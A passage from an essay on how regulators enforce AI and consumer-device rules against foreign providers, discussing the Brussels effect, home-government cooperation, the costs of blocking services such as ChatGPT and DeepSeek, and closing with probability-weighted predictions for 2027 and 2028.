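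South Korea has dealt better than the EU with representatives who exist mainly on paper. Since October 2025, its privacy law has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as its representative, rather than an outside firm. A similar rule would have done little against Eken, which had no American subsidiary and named an agent with a closed mailbox. The rule works for large companies that have local staff but would rather have regulators write to a law firm.

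### Is a large market enough?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide without a treaty. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that the effect depends on five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable of enforcing its rules, and the rules must be strict. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving. Consumer protection rules meet this condition because the consumers stay where they are. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper for a company than maintaining different versions.

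The cases support much of this. OpenAI extended many of Italy's changes to the rest of Europe, and Canadian children probably benefited from VTech's American order. Apitor signed an American order too, apparently without having an office in the country. The list of code signatories suggests the same reasoning works for AI, at least for companies that sell to European businesses.

The fifth condition is the weak one, because AI providers can easily offer different notices, settings and even features in each country. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Italy and left it in the German stores, X could adapt Grok for the Philippines, and Tencent excluded three markets with a sentence in a licence. Training is harder to vary by country, because a company trains a large model once and would pay a great deal to do it twice. If the Brussels effect works on AI, it should therefore show up in how companies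 test and document models before release. The AI Act's heaviest duties also apply there, which is encouraging for the Commission.

A provider can also avoid a market altogether, as Clearview did when it gave up its Canadian customers. The American government's involvement is harder to reconcile with Bradford's argument. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. As far as anyone knows, a toy maker in Shenzhen had no comparable government support.

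### Do regulators need the provider's home government?

Other scholars think that only an AI company's home country can control it properly. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023) come close to this view in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license and inspect its own AI developers, the organisation would check that each government did so, and members would refuse imports from countries without a certificate.

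The device cases show little cooperation between regulators. The FTC supplied the documents that Canada needed from Accusearch, and it worked well with the Canadian commissioner on VTech. But Kastlová's survey found that such help is rare, and VTech's home regulator in Hong Kong never published a result. A home government can also hinder a foreign regulator. XAG, the Chinese drone maker, told the FCC that China's export controls might forbid it to answer. The US Justice Department has sided with X against the Commission.

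The cases of Genesis, Wildec's app stores, DeepSeek in South Korea and OpenAI in Italy all led to some change without help from a home regulator. Open weights are the exception, because no government can get a dangerous model back once a company has published it. The only useful time to act is before release, when the weights are on servers in the company's own country. An EU inspector can't access those servers without permission. The argument for cooperation on open weights is therefore very strong, but the device cases give little reason to expect it soon.

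### What a block costs users

Christakis and Raj think the measures against DeepSeek protected users from a service with real faults but may have deepened Europe's dependence on American AI. In objecting to the code, Meta said Europe is "heading down the wrong" path, which is a broader version of the worry that strict rules leave Europeans with fewer and worse products.

The best measurement of the harm a block causes comes from Italy. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after ChatGPT went offline in Italy. It then recovered, partly because people got around the block. Searches and traffic data pointed to a rise in the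 use of VPNs and similar tools. An improved ChatGPT returned to Italy four weeks after the block began.

In the device cases, buyers and small dealers often bore the cost. German parents lost what they had paid for a doll, and an American dealer was left with $28,000 of Hikvision inventory. Those losses look acceptable for a doll that strangers could listen through, but they are harder to justify for a Hikvision camera in a hairdresser's, which may have had nothing wrong with it.

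There is only weak evidence that blocking DeepSeek makes Europeans more dependent on American AI. Most Europeans who used chatbots were already using American ones before DeepSeek arrived, and they had other reasons to carry on. A European company can also download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers, even if the app is blocked. Removing the app therefore does less harm and less good than either side tends to assume. A block harms users most when the service has no substitute and the regulator sets no conditions for its return. Italy's order against ChatGPT did set such conditions.

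### Predictions

The percentages below are rough judgments. About 15 cases can't support anything more precise.

- **OpenAI and Anthropic.** The Commission will open formal proceedings against at least one of them by the end of March 2027 (80%). It will not fine either before the end of 2027 (90%), since its earlier case against X took two years. If a case ends by the end of 2028, it will more likely end in binding commitments than in a fine (65%).
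- **Staying in the market.** Neither company will withdraw its main chatbot from the EU because of these inquiries by the end of 2027 (95%). Both have too many customers there, and the Commission is asking for better testing, which they need anyway.
- **Uncollected fines.** By the end of 2028 no EU authority will have collected a fine under the AI Act from a model provider with no subsidiary, staff or assets in the EU (95%).
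- **Cheap and expensive demands.** If the Commission publicly asks DeepSeek for a representative, a document or a clearer notice, the company will provide it within three months (75%). If the Commission or a national regulator orders it to keep Europeans' chats out of China, it will not have done so a year later (80%). Prompt compliance with the second demand would be good evidence for the Brussels effect.
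- **App stores.** Apple and Google will keep DeepSeek's app in the German stores through 2027 unless a court or authority gives them a binding order (80%). If one does, both will remove the app within 14 days, even if they appeal (85%).
- **Open weights.** If the Commission asks any provider to withdraw an open-weight model, at least one public website will still offer a working copy 30 days later (97%). This would hold even if the provider and Hugging Face both cooperated fully.
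- **Market exclusions.** By the end of 2027 at least two more developers with models above the 10²⁵ threshold will release weights under licences that exclude the EU (60%). European users will still be able to download them.
- **South Korea.** The first published measure against a foreign provider under the AI Basic Act will end with changes to notices, settings or paperwork, and the service will stay available or return within three months (75%).
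- **AI toys.** In June 2027, four months after New York's ban takes effect, a buyer in Buffalo will still be able to order a talking AI toy from a seller in Asia and have it delivered (95%). Amazon will not be selling one there under its own name or a recognised brand's (80%).
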